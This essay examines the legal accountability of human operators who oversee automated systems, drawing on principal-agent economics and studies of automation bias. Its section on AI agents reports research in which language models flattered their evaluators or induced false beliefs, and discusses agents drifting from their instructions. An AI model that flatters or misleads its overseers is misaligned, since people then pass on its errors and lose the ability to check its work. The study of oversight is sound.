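# Legal accountability of human operators who keep discretion over automated systems

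## Who is the human in the loop, and what is left to that person's discretion?

Many automated systems leave some decisions to a person, who can approve or replace what the software proposes, change its settings or switch it off. Engineers and lawyers call this person a "human in the loop" when she takes part in the system's decisions before or while they take effect. She is the operator, and her discretion is her freedom to choose between actions that both the rules and the system allow. Legal accountability concerns how she must use that discretion, who may question her about it afterwards, and who is liable if she uses it badly.

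Suppose a bank uses software to detect fraud. Every morning the software recommends freezing forty accounts, and an employee reviews each one. She sees a risk score and the transactions behind it, then clicks a button to approve or refuse the freeze. If she approves it, the customer may be unable to pay the rent that day, but if she refuses and the fraud was real, stolen money leaves the bank.

The employee is the operator here. The bank is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. It is also her principal, the party on whose behalf she acts. The company that built the software is the developer. The customers are the people affected, and they bear the consequences of her decision although she does not act for them. In other cases, the deployer and the principal are different parties. For example, a manager who can override a trading program may work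 for a fund company but invest on behalf of the fund's clients.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) recounts how Michigan's unemployment agency used the MIDAS software to find benefit fraud. MIDAS flagged people and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them did not check. When no answer came, it charged them with fraud and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, with nobody at the agency involved. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. The cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest, so the gap between the two figures does not reliably measure the effect of review. Even at face value, a 44% error rate makes human review a poor safeguard. The state nevertheless settled a class action by promising to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

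### Degrees of involvement

The bank's employee is in the loop because no freeze takes effect until she approves it. She would be on the loop if freezes took effect at once and she supervised them, stepping in only to lift those that looked wrong. If nobody could intervene in the freezes, people would be out of the loop. The head of the fraud department never sees an individual account but is in command, because that person decides what the software is for and whether the bank uses it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the four terms roughly these meanings.

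Usage varies, though. Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can change, approve or immediately implement an individual decision as in the loop, so the employee who lifts freezes still qualifies, as does a person who rubber-stamps everything. They deliberately leave out any test of effectiveness, because laws do put ineffective people into loops and a stricter definition would hide them. They also warn that the answer depends on where one draws the loop. An elevator has a human in the loop if its task includes choosing the floor, but not if its task is only to travel between floors. The answer for the bank also depends on where the loop is drawn, because the engineer who picked the training data and the manager who set the risk threshold shaped every freeze before the employee could lift it.

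Chiodo and colleagues offer a more exact measure of what the person contributes. They model the whole arrangement as an oracle machine, a device from computability theory: a computer that can pause, put a question to an outside source (the oracle) and carry on with the answer. The operator is the oracle. A question to her counts as real only if more than one final output is still possible after it, and her power to halt the machine with no output does not add to that number. The arrangement then falls under one of three headings:

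- Trivial monitoring, with no real questions. The machine computes a fixed function of its input, and she can only stop it.
- Endpoint action, with exactly one real question, whose answer becomes the output (a "many-one reduction").
- Involved interaction, with more than one real question and perhaps no limit on their number (a "Turing reduction" that is not also a many-one reduction).

The bank's employee, who has only two buttons, is a trivial monitor, like a driver who can only take or ignore the single route that a navigation program suggests. If she could choose between a freeze, a spending limit and a telephone call to the customer, her choice would be an endpoint action. If she could also correct the record and rerun the analysis as often as she liked, she would be involved in the full sense. Lawyers should be wary of the word "trivial", because it describes the computation and not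 the importance of the employee's power. Her power to cancel a freeze matters greatly to a customer whose rent is due, and Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that a bare power to stop may be crucial for safety. They favour more involvement, since it lets a person catch problems earlier, but they concede that each real question adds branches to the computation and makes its course harder to predict.

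Approving each action becomes impractical when software takes many small actions on its own initiative. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine an AI agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the leader of a research group. If she reviews every reply, she loses the benefit of having the agent. If she only checks general patterns occasionally, she may miss a message that betrayed a confidence. They propose that, before the agent starts, she write down rules, values and conditions for referring a matter back to her, then later inspect its logs and revise the rules. Some researchers call this a human over the loop. Baum and colleagues draw on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who divided the work of supervising an automated process into planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Supervising AI agents involves less monitoring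 and more planning and teaching beforehand and learning afterwards. The leader keeps her discretion, but she exercises most of it when setting and revising the rules rather than when deciding on individual messages.

### The forms discretion takes

People usually think of the operator as approving the system's proposal or overriding it, which means replacing or blocking its output. An operator may also set parameters. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who changes the search terms of a document-review tool partway through a case; the bank's employee might lower the score at which the software proposes a freeze. She may supply data, such as a customer's report of a stolen card, or forget to supply it. She may handle exceptions, which are cases that do not fit the software's general assumptions. A program's estimate of the risk of a medical treatment may depend on blood transfusions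 being available, so a doctor whose patient refuses them on religious grounds has to set the estimate aside. Some operators can change the software itself, while others can only stop it.

Crootof and colleagues observe that lawmakers tend to focus on the individual involved in a particular decision. That focus covers approvals and overrides, which are usually recorded with a name and a time, better than it covers the other forms of discretion, which can matter more. One change to the threshold could freeze more accounts than a year of careless approvals without leaving a trace in any customer's file.

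An operator can also have the power to override a system without having the discretion to do so. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that an early-warning system's report of American missiles was a false alarm, and he held back from responding with force. He acted against his orders, so strictly speaking he had no discretion, only the practical ability to override. Rules that bind operators tightly to a procedure would have taken away the judgement that people now credit him with.

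### Nine reasons for putting a person there

An operator's duties depend on why she is in the loop, but legislators seldom state the reason. Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles for a human in the loop, which can overlap. The last column of the table below applies each role to the bank's employee.

| Role | What the person is there for | What it asks of the bank's employee |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To catch errors, allow for unusual circumstances or counter bias | To check each case, with power to change the result |
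| Resilience | To take over or shut down when the system fails | To notice a malfunction and know how to stop it |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for decisions | To understand why the software flagged the account |
| Dignitary | To treat the affected person as more than a data record | To hear the customer and consider the individual case |
| Accountability | To carry legal or moral responsibility | To have real control, or else she merely absorbs blame |
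| Stand-in | To show that someone has done something about automation | To be present |
| Friction | To slow the process down | To take time, even over easy cases |
| Warm body | To preserve a human job | To turn up |
| Interface | To connect the system with its users | To enter and pass on information accurately |

Crootof and colleagues explain what three of these roles require. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons needs insight into the machine's decision but doesn't need the power to change it. A "liability sponge", a person whose function is to take the blame, may only need to be present, even without any power.

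The employee's duties also depend on her role. Suppose she approves all forty freezes in four minutes and every one happens to be correct. If her role was to correct errors, she was careless, though no customer lost anything. If it was to add friction, she failed outright. If the bank kept her on only to preserve a job, she did everything it wanted. A disciplinary panel that does not know which role she had will struggle to say what she did wrong.

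Organisations have reasons to blur the role of the human in the loop. A profession that wants to protect its jobs will find it easier to argue that its members catch mistakes. This is often true, but the argument can distract policymakers from requiring better software. A developer is unlikely to admit that it wants a driver at the wheel to absorb liability. Crootof and colleagues therefore want legislators to state the role, or at least to make those who design and deploy the system state it, with fines or a presumption of bad faith for those who refuse. They thought that even the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, whose Article 14 dealt with human oversight, mixed correcting errors with protecting dignity.

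### Accountability is not oversight

People use "accountability" loosely to praise any organisation that behaves openly and responsibly. *Two Concepts of Accountability*, by the political scientist Mark Bovens, distinguishes this use, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism, which is the sense that matters for law. Under the definition in Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), an actor must explain and defend their conduct to a particular forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These range from fines and civil remedies to a ruined reputation. They need only be possible, and they may come from outside the forum. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen obtain redress without any formal power to punish. The forum need not be the actor's principal, and a court usually is not.

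This definition excludes much of what passes for accountability. If the bank logs every decision the employee makes but nobody reads the log, her work may be transparent, but she is accountable to no one. If the bank's auditors read it, can call her in and can have her disciplined, she is accountable to the bank. The customer can complain, but neither she nor the bank has to justify the freeze in response until a court, a regulator or an ombudsman takes up the complaint.

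Baum and colleagues describe human oversight as a practice for reducing risk while a system is running. The operator examines the machine, whereas in accountability a forum examines the operator, normally after the event. People who expect questions later may take more care beforehand, but an operator can also oversee a system well without being accountable to anyone, or be held accountable for a result she had no power to change.

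### The vocabulary of liability

Liability is one kind of consequence, and it has its own legal terms. A duty is something the law requires a person to do or not do, often to protect someone else. A breach is a failure to comply with a duty. Negligence is breaching a duty to take reasonable care and thereby causing harm. A customer who sued the bank's employee for negligence would first have to establish that she owed him such a duty, which can be difficult when the loss is purely financial.

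Under strict liability, the person responsible for certain activities or products must pay for the harm they cause, however careful that person was. Many legal systems apply this rule to makers of defective products. Baum and colleagues borrow the idea for ethics, arguing that whoever sets an AI agent's rules must answer for what it does regardless of fault, because that person had the chance to take precautions. They mean that the person must give reasons, not that they must pay damages.

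Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. This can produce liability with very little accountability in Bovens's sense, since a bank may pay a customer even though the employee who froze the account never explains her decision to anyone. The party with the burden of proof must establish a disputed fact, and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In most civil claims, that party is the claimant. This disadvantages the bank's customer, because the bank holds the record of how long the employee looked at his file.

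### What the operator needs in return

Crootof and colleagues suggest that it may be legitimate to hold the person in the loop responsible if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A doctor who is free to reject a recommendation from diagnostic software may meet that test, but many operators do not. Crootof and colleagues cite sixteen known cases in which Tesla's Autopilot handed control back to the driver less than a second before a crash. They also describe the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The captain had used his authority to put an unreliable navigation system into manual mode, but he did not know that this removed several safeguards, including one against transferring the steering by accident. The Navy charged him with homicide, while those who developed and installed the system faced no known consequences.

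An operator who fears for her job is also unlikely to use the authority she has on paper. According to Fox Rothschild's *Effective Human Oversight of Automated Decision Making Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of the European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), operators should be able to override the system and act independently "without fear of repercussions". They also need the relevant information and an interface they can understand. Under a later EDPS checklist (2026), lighter safeguards may be enough for minor matters, but processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk needs formal and fail-safe oversight. In every case, the checklist calls for a clear definition of the oversight, proper documentation and training. That training would sensibly cover automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without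 enough scrutiny.

Guidance of this sort describes good practice for deployers, but it does not by itself give the operator a claim she can take to court. American railway regulation goes further and imposes binding duties on designers. Crootof and colleagues report that federal rules require designers of automatic train-stopping systems to give the human operator adequate warning before she must act, and timely feedback on what the system has done and why.

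## Why is an operator with discretion hard to check?

An operator who has the information, time and authority to decide well can still decide badly without her employer noticing. Economists study this problem in principal-agent theory. Stephen Ross wrote in *The Economic Theory of Agency* (1973) that an agency relationship arises when one party, the agent, acts for another, the principal, in a particular range of decisions. The bank's fraud reviewer is an agent in this sense.

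The bank could remove the problem by leaving her nothing to decide. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) explains why companies rarely do this to their managers. A manager ordered to buy raw materials at a fixed price would miss a saving if the market fell. An order to buy at the lowest price would work better, but the manager would then have to ignore a supplier's poor quality or bad relations with its workforce. Fagan expects discretion to lose value where a machine can compute the right decision. Companies keep it elsewhere because nobody can foresee every change in circumstances.

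### Hidden action and hidden information

*The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) distinguishes two kinds of principal-agent problem. In a hidden-action problem, the principal cannot see what the agent does, and the result depends partly on luck, so a bad result does not prove that the agent was careless. A patient, for example, cannot tell how diligent a doctor has been. In a hidden-information problem, the principal may see what the agent did but lacks some fact that the agent knew, so the principal cannot judge whether the action was right.

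The bank faces both problems. It can record that its employee clicked "approve", but not whether she thought about the transactions on her screen. If she refuses a freeze because she recognises a harmless pattern of payments, the bank may not be able to tell whether she used good judgement or did the customer a favour.

Arrow extends the analysis to people who never hired the agent. He treats a careless driver as the agent and the person the driver injures as the principal, though he admits that this is an odd use of language. Lawyers would not call the bank's customer the employee's principal, but the customer has the same difficulty, because he can see that his account was frozen but not how much care went into freezing it.

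Automation adds another gap in knowledge. The employee knows more than the bank about how she reviewed an account, but she may not understand the software well enough to review it soundly. For example, she may see a risk score of 87 without knowing how often scores that high are wrong. When she approves the freeze, the bank cannot tell whether she agreed with the score or simply deferred to it, and she may not be sure herself.

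### Judging care from results

If the bank cannot see how carefully she works, it can try to infer this from other evidence. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmström, 1979) shows that when a principal sets an agent's pay, a signal has value if and only if it carries information about the agent's conduct that the result alone does not. Even a very noisy signal of this kind is worth using if it costs nothing to collect and use. In one of the paper's examples, a machine repairman should be paid more if an inspection shows that the breakdown began in a component outside his control.

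The strength of a day without mistakes as evidence of care depends on how much more likely it is under careful work than under careless work. Suppose 5% of the fraud software's recommendations are wrong, and the bank eventually learns of every mistake that gets through. A careful employee catches four out of five errors, and a careless one approves everything. Over a day of forty accounts, the careful employee has a 67% chance of letting no mistakes through and the careless one has a 13% chance, so a day without mistakes is fairly good evidence of care. Better software makes its operator harder to judge by results. If only 0.5% of the recommendations are wrong, the chances become 96% and 82%, and the bank can learn almost nothing about the employee from a day without mistakes.

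The size of the harm can be poor evidence too. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), considers a householder who can take precautions against burglary but cannot influence how much a burglar steals. The insurer should charge a fixed deductible after a break-in and cover the rest, because the amount stolen is no evidence of the precautions he took. Similarly, whether a wrongful freeze inconveniences the customer for a day or leads to the loss of his home may depend on when his rent was due, which the employee did not know.

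The 1979 paper shows that a principal need not check constantly, and can still obtain useful information at lower cost by investigating only after bad results or choosing cases at random. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb find that the gains from more precise information fall towards zero as the agency problem weakens. *Moral Hazard Severity and Contract Design* (2005) deals with an agent who must both do the work and report honestly when it is finished. In that setting, Holmström's test alone is not enough to decide whether a signal belongs in the contract. This matters for operators who write the records used to judge them.

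### Formal and real authority

Even a superior with an unlimited right to overrule the operator may have little control over her. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Real authority belongs to whoever has the relevant information. A poorly informed superior will usually approve a subordinate's proposal, because any alternative might turn out worse.

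Suppose the bank's employee can propose new settings for the fraud software, and her manager must approve them. The manager has time to study the options on 10% of occasions, and the employee understands them on 80%. When the manager has studied the options, the manager chooses the setting. When only the employee understands them, which happens on 72% of occasions (0.9 × 0.8), the manager approves the employee's preferred setting. On the remaining 18%, neither knows enough, and they leave the settings alone. Although the manager has formal authority to approve or reject every change, the manager has real authority over the outcome on only 10% of occasions.

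The harm depends on how far the employee's aims diverge from the manager's. If the employee's favourite setting gives the manager on average 60% of the benefit of the best one, the manager obtains 0.1 + 0.72 × 0.6, or about 53% of the greatest possible benefit. A manager who is overloaded or must decide urgently loses more control. Closer checking would regain some control, but it takes the manager's time, and Aghion and Tirole show that an employee who expects to be overruled has less reason to study the options.

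The same reasoning applies between the employee and the software. She has formal authority over every freeze because none takes effect without her approval. But if she does not understand the score, accepting it will usually look safer than substituting a guess, so the software's output in effect decides the case. A right to override it changes little unless she also learns enough to use that right.

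### How much discretion to allow

A principal who cannot check each decision can still restrict the available choices, and economists have a standard model for finding the best restriction. Suppose the bank's employee decides how long to hold a suspicious payment, from no time (0) to ten days (1). The right length varies from case to case, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and only she knows it. She always prefers a hold 0.2 (two days) longer than the right one, because a missed fraud would embarrass her and an overlong hold would not. The bank's loss is the square of the error, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. The bank cannot adjust her pay to correct her preference, but it can commit to a rule.

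With full discretion, she overshoots by 0.2 every time, so the loss is 0.2², or 0.04. If the bank instead fixes every hold at five days, it removes her bias but also loses the benefit of her knowledge. The average loss is then the average squared distance between 0.5 and the right length, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. The bank's loss is therefore smaller when it gives her full discretion than when it fixes every hold.

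The bank could also ask for her advice and then decide for itself, but she has a reason to exaggerate. Formulas in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) imply that with a bias of 0.2, she can credibly convey only whether the right hold is shorter or longer than one day. The bank would then set a hold of either half a day or five and a half days, with an average loss of 0.061. Keeping her only as an adviser is therefore worse for the bank than giving her full discretion. Once the bias reaches 0.25, her advice conveys nothing.

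The best rule is a cap. Write *b* for her bias and *c* for the cap. She chooses her preferred length when it is below *c*, and otherwise she chooses *c*. The average loss is

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

The first term covers the cases in which she is free and overshoots by *b*, and the second covers the cases in which the cap stops her. The derivative with respect to *c* is b² − (1 − c)², which is zero when c = 1 − b. For a bias of 0.2, the cap is therefore 0.8, or eight days. It stops her whenever the right length is between six and ten days, a range that averages eight. Substituting 1 − b for *c* gives a loss of b² − (4/3)b³, or about 0.029. Jain and Roy state the same rule and credit the underlying work to Holmström and others.

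| Her bias | Loss with full discretion | Best cap | Loss with that cap | Loss with a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.5 or more, she wants a hold of at least five days even when the right length is zero. Under a five-day cap she would therefore choose five days in every case, which is the same as a fixed rule, so her discretion has no value. As Jain and Roy point out, a principal who can set caps gains most from learning that the conflict is large, because that is when to withdraw discretion.

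These figures depend on the assumptions. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that a single unbroken range of permitted choices is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) gives a case where a cap is not best. Suppose the right hold is equally likely to be four or nine days, and the employee wants one day too many. If the bank permits only four-day and nine-day holds, she picks the right one every time, whereas the best cap still loses 0.005 on average.

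Discretion can be useful even when the employee's bias is large. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World (2022)* considers an agent who makes two decisions at once. If the employee has two payments to hold and wants to hold each at least five days too long, separate caps give her no useful choice, but a combined limit of ten days does. She will use all ten days, and because she exaggerates both holds by the same amount, she will divide the days so that the difference between the holds is correct. This reduces the average loss per payment to 1/24, half the loss under the fixed rule.

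All these calculations also assume that the operator already knows the right answer. Ball and Gao (2024) study agents who must first find it out, and show that the principal may benefit from forbidding some intermediate choices. An operator who has not studied the case would prefer a moderate choice, so removing that option gives her a reason to study the case. This may suit operators who do not understand their system, if the information they need is available.

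### When a sanction deters

Restricting choices does not stop an operator from abusing those that remain. For that, the principal or the law must make abuse unprofitable. If she cares only about money and weighs risks by their average cost, she will behave when

probability of detection × sanction ≥ private gain

Suppose a fund manager could make $100,000 by overriding a trading program to favour her own investments. If she has a 5% chance of being caught, the sanction must be at least $2 million to deter her. That figure covers everything she would lose if caught, including any gain she has to hand back.

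In theory, high penalties can make up for rare checks. Holmström observed in 1979 that an arbitrarily small chance of checking is enough if the principal can impose such penalties and a check reveals the agent's conduct precisely. He also noted that an agent's wealth limits what she can be made to pay. If the chance of detection is 5%, it takes a $2 million penalty to deter a $100,000 gain, and a fund manager who owns $500,000 cannot pay that. The chance of detection must rise to 20% to deter her. At 5%, the threat of losing everything she owns deters only gains of up to $25,000. Prison or the loss of her career can add to the sanction, but a larger fine cannot. Reliable logs raise the chance of detection, and collusion with the person who checks her lowers it.

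Mistaken findings of guilt weaken deterrence further. If an honest manager has a 1% chance of the same sanction, misconduct increases her risk by only four percentage points, and the sanction must rise to $2.5 million to deter it. The honest manager also bears a risk she cannot avoid, and may demand higher pay or leave the job.

### Where the theory runs out

Rewards and penalties work best when the principal can measure what matters. In his lecture, Holmström gives a formula for the share of measured output that an agent should receive in a simple model with a single task:

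share = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

Here *r* is the agent's aversion to risk, σ² is the noise in the measurement, and c″ is how quickly extra effort becomes harder. With no noise, the agent should receive the full value of each extra unit of output. If *r*, σ² and c″ all equal 1, the agent should receive half. Incentives should be weaker when measurement is noisier, because otherwise the principal must compensate the agent for bearing a large risk.

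Most operators have several tasks, and some are much easier to measure than others. Holmström describes how Wells Fargo pressed its branch managers to meet sales targets. Some opened accounts in customers' names without telling them. The bank earned about $2.6 million from these accounts and paid $185 million in penalties. In Atlanta, where schools were under pressure over test results, investigators found cheating at 44 of 56 schools. Holmström concludes that the best way to encourage work that is hard to measure may be to reduce the reward for work that is easy to measure. If two tasks compete fully for the agent's time and the principal cannot measure one of them at all, it is best to offer no incentive for either.

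Sanctions can distort judgement in the same way. The bank will probably learn of a fraud that its employee missed, but it may never learn that she froze an honest customer's account. If it punishes only the mistakes it can see, she has reason to freeze doubtful accounts even when she believes the customer is innocent. The bank would then need a cap to contain a bias that it created itself. A heavier penalty for missed fraud would increase that bias without making her more careful.

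The theory also assumes self-interest. Arrow regarded doctors and patients as an almost perfect example of a principal-agent relationship, yet a doctor's fee does not depend on whether the patient recovers. Malpractice liability partly links the two, but Arrow thought professional ethics and reputation did much to keep doctors acting in their patients' interests. He also noted that superiors judge employees on criteria they could not have stated in advance, and that complicated contracts are costly to write, understand and verify. These limits are reasons not to rely on penalties alone, but the deterrence condition still applies to an operator who is in fact self-interested. The threat of punishment may persuade an honest operator who misunderstands her software to study it, but it will not help if nobody can explain the output to her.

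### When the agent is software

Operators increasingly delegate tasks to AI agents. An operator who does so is still her employer's agent, but she is also in the position of a principal towards the software. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) apply principal-agent theory to AI agents built on large language models, drawing mainly on American law. They argue that someone who chooses an AI agent without reasonable care could be liable for negligent selection, and someone who fails to monitor it could be liable for negligent supervision. If the AI agent then picks other AI agents for parts of the task, a bad choice is more likely to count as a failure of supervision. Their argument relies on laboratory findings and hypothetical cases, and concerns how existing law could apply rather than what courts have decided.

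AI agents differ from human agents in several ways. Legal agency requires both parties to agree, and Gabison and Xian argue that current AI agents cannot. To set incentives, the principal would need to know what, if anything, "motivates" the software. Deterrence does not directly apply to an AI agent with no assets or career to lose. A sanction has to reach a person or company that can change how it behaves.

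Baum and colleagues keep the economists' tools of authorised actions, constraints and reports but reject the assumption that an AI agent has interests of its own which incentives must align. They worry instead that its dispositions may differ from its principal's instructions or drift away from them. A human subordinate learns an employer's priorities through training and conversation, and a manager can ask whether the subordinate understands why something matters. Such a conversation may not change an AI agent's later behaviour, so they want the principal's rules and values in writing before the agent starts.

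Caps carry over to AI agents better than incentives do, because a spending limit enforced by the payment system holds regardless of why the agent makes its choices. Calculating the best limit is harder, because the standard model assumes that the agent's bias is constant and known. Gabison and Xian cite evidence that language models' behaviour can change between trials, or when a user rephrases the same request. Newer systems may be steadier, but a principal would have to test that for the task at hand.

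AI agents can also widen the knowledge gap between the operator and her own principal. Gabison and Xian point to research in which language models flattered the people evaluating them or induced false beliefs. If the bank's employee relies on an AI agent's misleading summary of an account, she may pass the error on in good faith. Even if the bank then questioned her closely and she answered honestly, it might not discover what went wrong.

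## How well do people oversee automated systems, and does being answerable help?

An operator can fail by accepting a wrong output or by overriding a right one. Medical experiments have mostly measured wrongful acceptance, while studies of employers and courts have measured wrongful overrides. Much less research tests whether operators do better when they expect to answer for their decisions, although legal accountability is based on the assumption that they do.

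### Accepting wrong outputs

*Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues under which automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the machine did not report it, as when the bank's employee overlooks a theft that the software did not flag. In a commission error, the operator follows a wrong recommendation, as when the employee approves the software's recommendation to freeze an honest customer's account.

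Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a study by Wang and colleagues (2023) as an example of legally required oversight failing. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without, two weeks apart and in random order. The researchers told them how accurate the system was, showed them examples of its mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely.

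With the system's help, average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The clinicians still made 290 errors in 8,000 diagnoses. In 132 of these (45.5%), the clinician had been right without help but gave a wrong answer after seeing the system's wrong diagnosis. The researchers attributed these errors to automation bias. None of the clinicians they interviewed believed that the system had misled them.

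The 45.5% figure is easy to misread. It is a share of the few errors that remained, so a better system could raise it just by removing more of the other errors. The published breakdown of the 8,000 diagnoses lets readers work out how the clinicians did when the system was right and when it was wrong.

| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy when the AI was right (91% of cases) | Accuracy when the AI was wrong (9%) | Accuracy overall |
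|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 88% | 77% | 87% |
| AI alone | 100% | 0% | 91% |
| Clinician with AI | 99% | 67% | 96% |

The clinicians working with the system were more accurate than either the clinicians or the system alone, so human correction helped. When the system was wrong, they reached the right answer in two thirds of cases, but without its advice they would have done so in more than three quarters. Some of the 132 errors may be ordinary inconsistency, because in 0.8% of diagnoses clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one even though the system was wrong.

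The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a harsher test by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. (The 45.5% matches Wang's figure by coincidence.) These results show that expertise gives only partial protection, but they are not estimates of error rates in hospitals, because the AI product wasn't real and the experiment encouraged trust before testing it.

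The evidence is discouraging on whether explanations help operators notice mistakes, as designers often hope they will. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) summarises a randomised survey of hospital clinicians from 13 American states. Systematically biased AI predictions reduced their accuracy to 61.7%, and adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. That improvement was not statistically significant. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports another experiment, in which doctors who saw explanations tied to the individual image were right 92.8% of the time when the advice was correct and 23.6% when it was wrong. These explanations made them trust the diagnosis more quickly in both cases.

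### Overriding right outputs

Operators can be too ready to accept what an automated system recommends, but research on hiring suggests that a law encouraging them to disagree more would often make decisions worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service jobs. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire against the rating. After the firms introduced the test, new employees stayed about 25% longer. This was a useful gain, because half of the employees who left these jobs did so within 99 days.

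The researchers then compared 445 managers, who had made 91,000 hires with the test in use. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant over a better-rated one. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even when they chose from similar applicants. If managers overruled the test only when they knew something useful, their exceptions should have improved the results.

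The study was observational, and its data did not record job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green one had declined would look as if she had overruled the test. Hoffman and colleagues chose comparisons that reduce this problem but could not remove it. They also checked whether managers had accepted shorter service from their hires in exchange for better work, and found no sign of this in the firms that measured output per hour. They suggest that firms might limit the number of exceptions, much like the caps that economists recommend for a biased agent.

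Bail decisions allow a closer test of human oversight because the judge's legal aim is narrow. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large city in the eastern United States where judges decide who goes free before trial. The judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested for a new crime. An algorithm gives them risk scores and a recommendation.

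A strict judge will see little misconduct simply because she releases few people. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

effect of discretion = misconduct rate among those the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

Suppose a judge releases 70% of defendants, and 18% of those released miss court or are arrested again. If releasing the 70% with the lowest risk scores would have led to a rate of 16%, her discretion raised the rate by two percentage points. The 16% figure is hard to obtain because nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. But cases reached the judges almost at random, so stricter and more lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers therefore used the lenient judges' results to estimate how people detained by stricter judges would have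 behaved.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The more and less skilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar experience, although the more skilled judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more skilled judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled put more on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also tended to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been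 arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

These results come from one city and a simple points-based tool in use from 2016 to early 2020. A more accurate tool might leave even skilled judges less to correct, though it would still lack any facts that were not entered into it. The results also depend on the assumption that judges pursue only the aim the law allows. The patterns were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants, which makes it less likely that other aims explain the results.

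An operator's override rate gives a court or regulator only weak evidence of how well she does her job. She may rarely override her software because it is good, or often override it because she is overconfident. A deployer has to check whether the overrides improved the results.

Another option is to control which outputs the operator sees. Wang's team estimated that hiding the AI diagnoses most likely to mislead would reduce automation bias by 41.7%, but they simulated this rather than testing it on clinicians. In a 2026 simulation, *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, hiding doubtful predictions helped when the person was more accurate than the system, but showing everything was better when the system was more accurate.

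Better software can also make its operator less useful. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* found that recruiters given lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. The effect came mainly from the more experienced recruiters. This is rarely a good reason to buy worse software, but a deployer cannot assume that an operator who supervised an older version well will stay as alert with a newer one.

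### Does accountability make people more careful?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a simulated flight task to test whether accountability reduces automation bias (*Accountability and Automation Bias*, 2000). Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less bias. The researchers traced omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors to ignoring other information and believing that the machine's judgement was superior. Accountability may reduce inattention more easily than misplaced trust, since an operator who believes the machine's judgement is better may see no reason to check it.

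In *Check the box!*, a later experiment on AI-assisted hiring, the quality of people's decisions depended on how thoroughly they verified the system's output. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that showing ratings on several factors instead of a single score helped. Telling users that they were responsible for the final decision did not help.

The two results can both be true. Telling someone that she is responsible does not make her accountable in Bovens's sense unless a forum may later ask her to explain herself. The bank's employee has little new reason to read the file if the approval screen only adds "you are responsible for this decision", but she has a stronger reason if an auditor will ask her to justify five of today's approvals. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require an experiment that compares a bare reminder with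 a real review.

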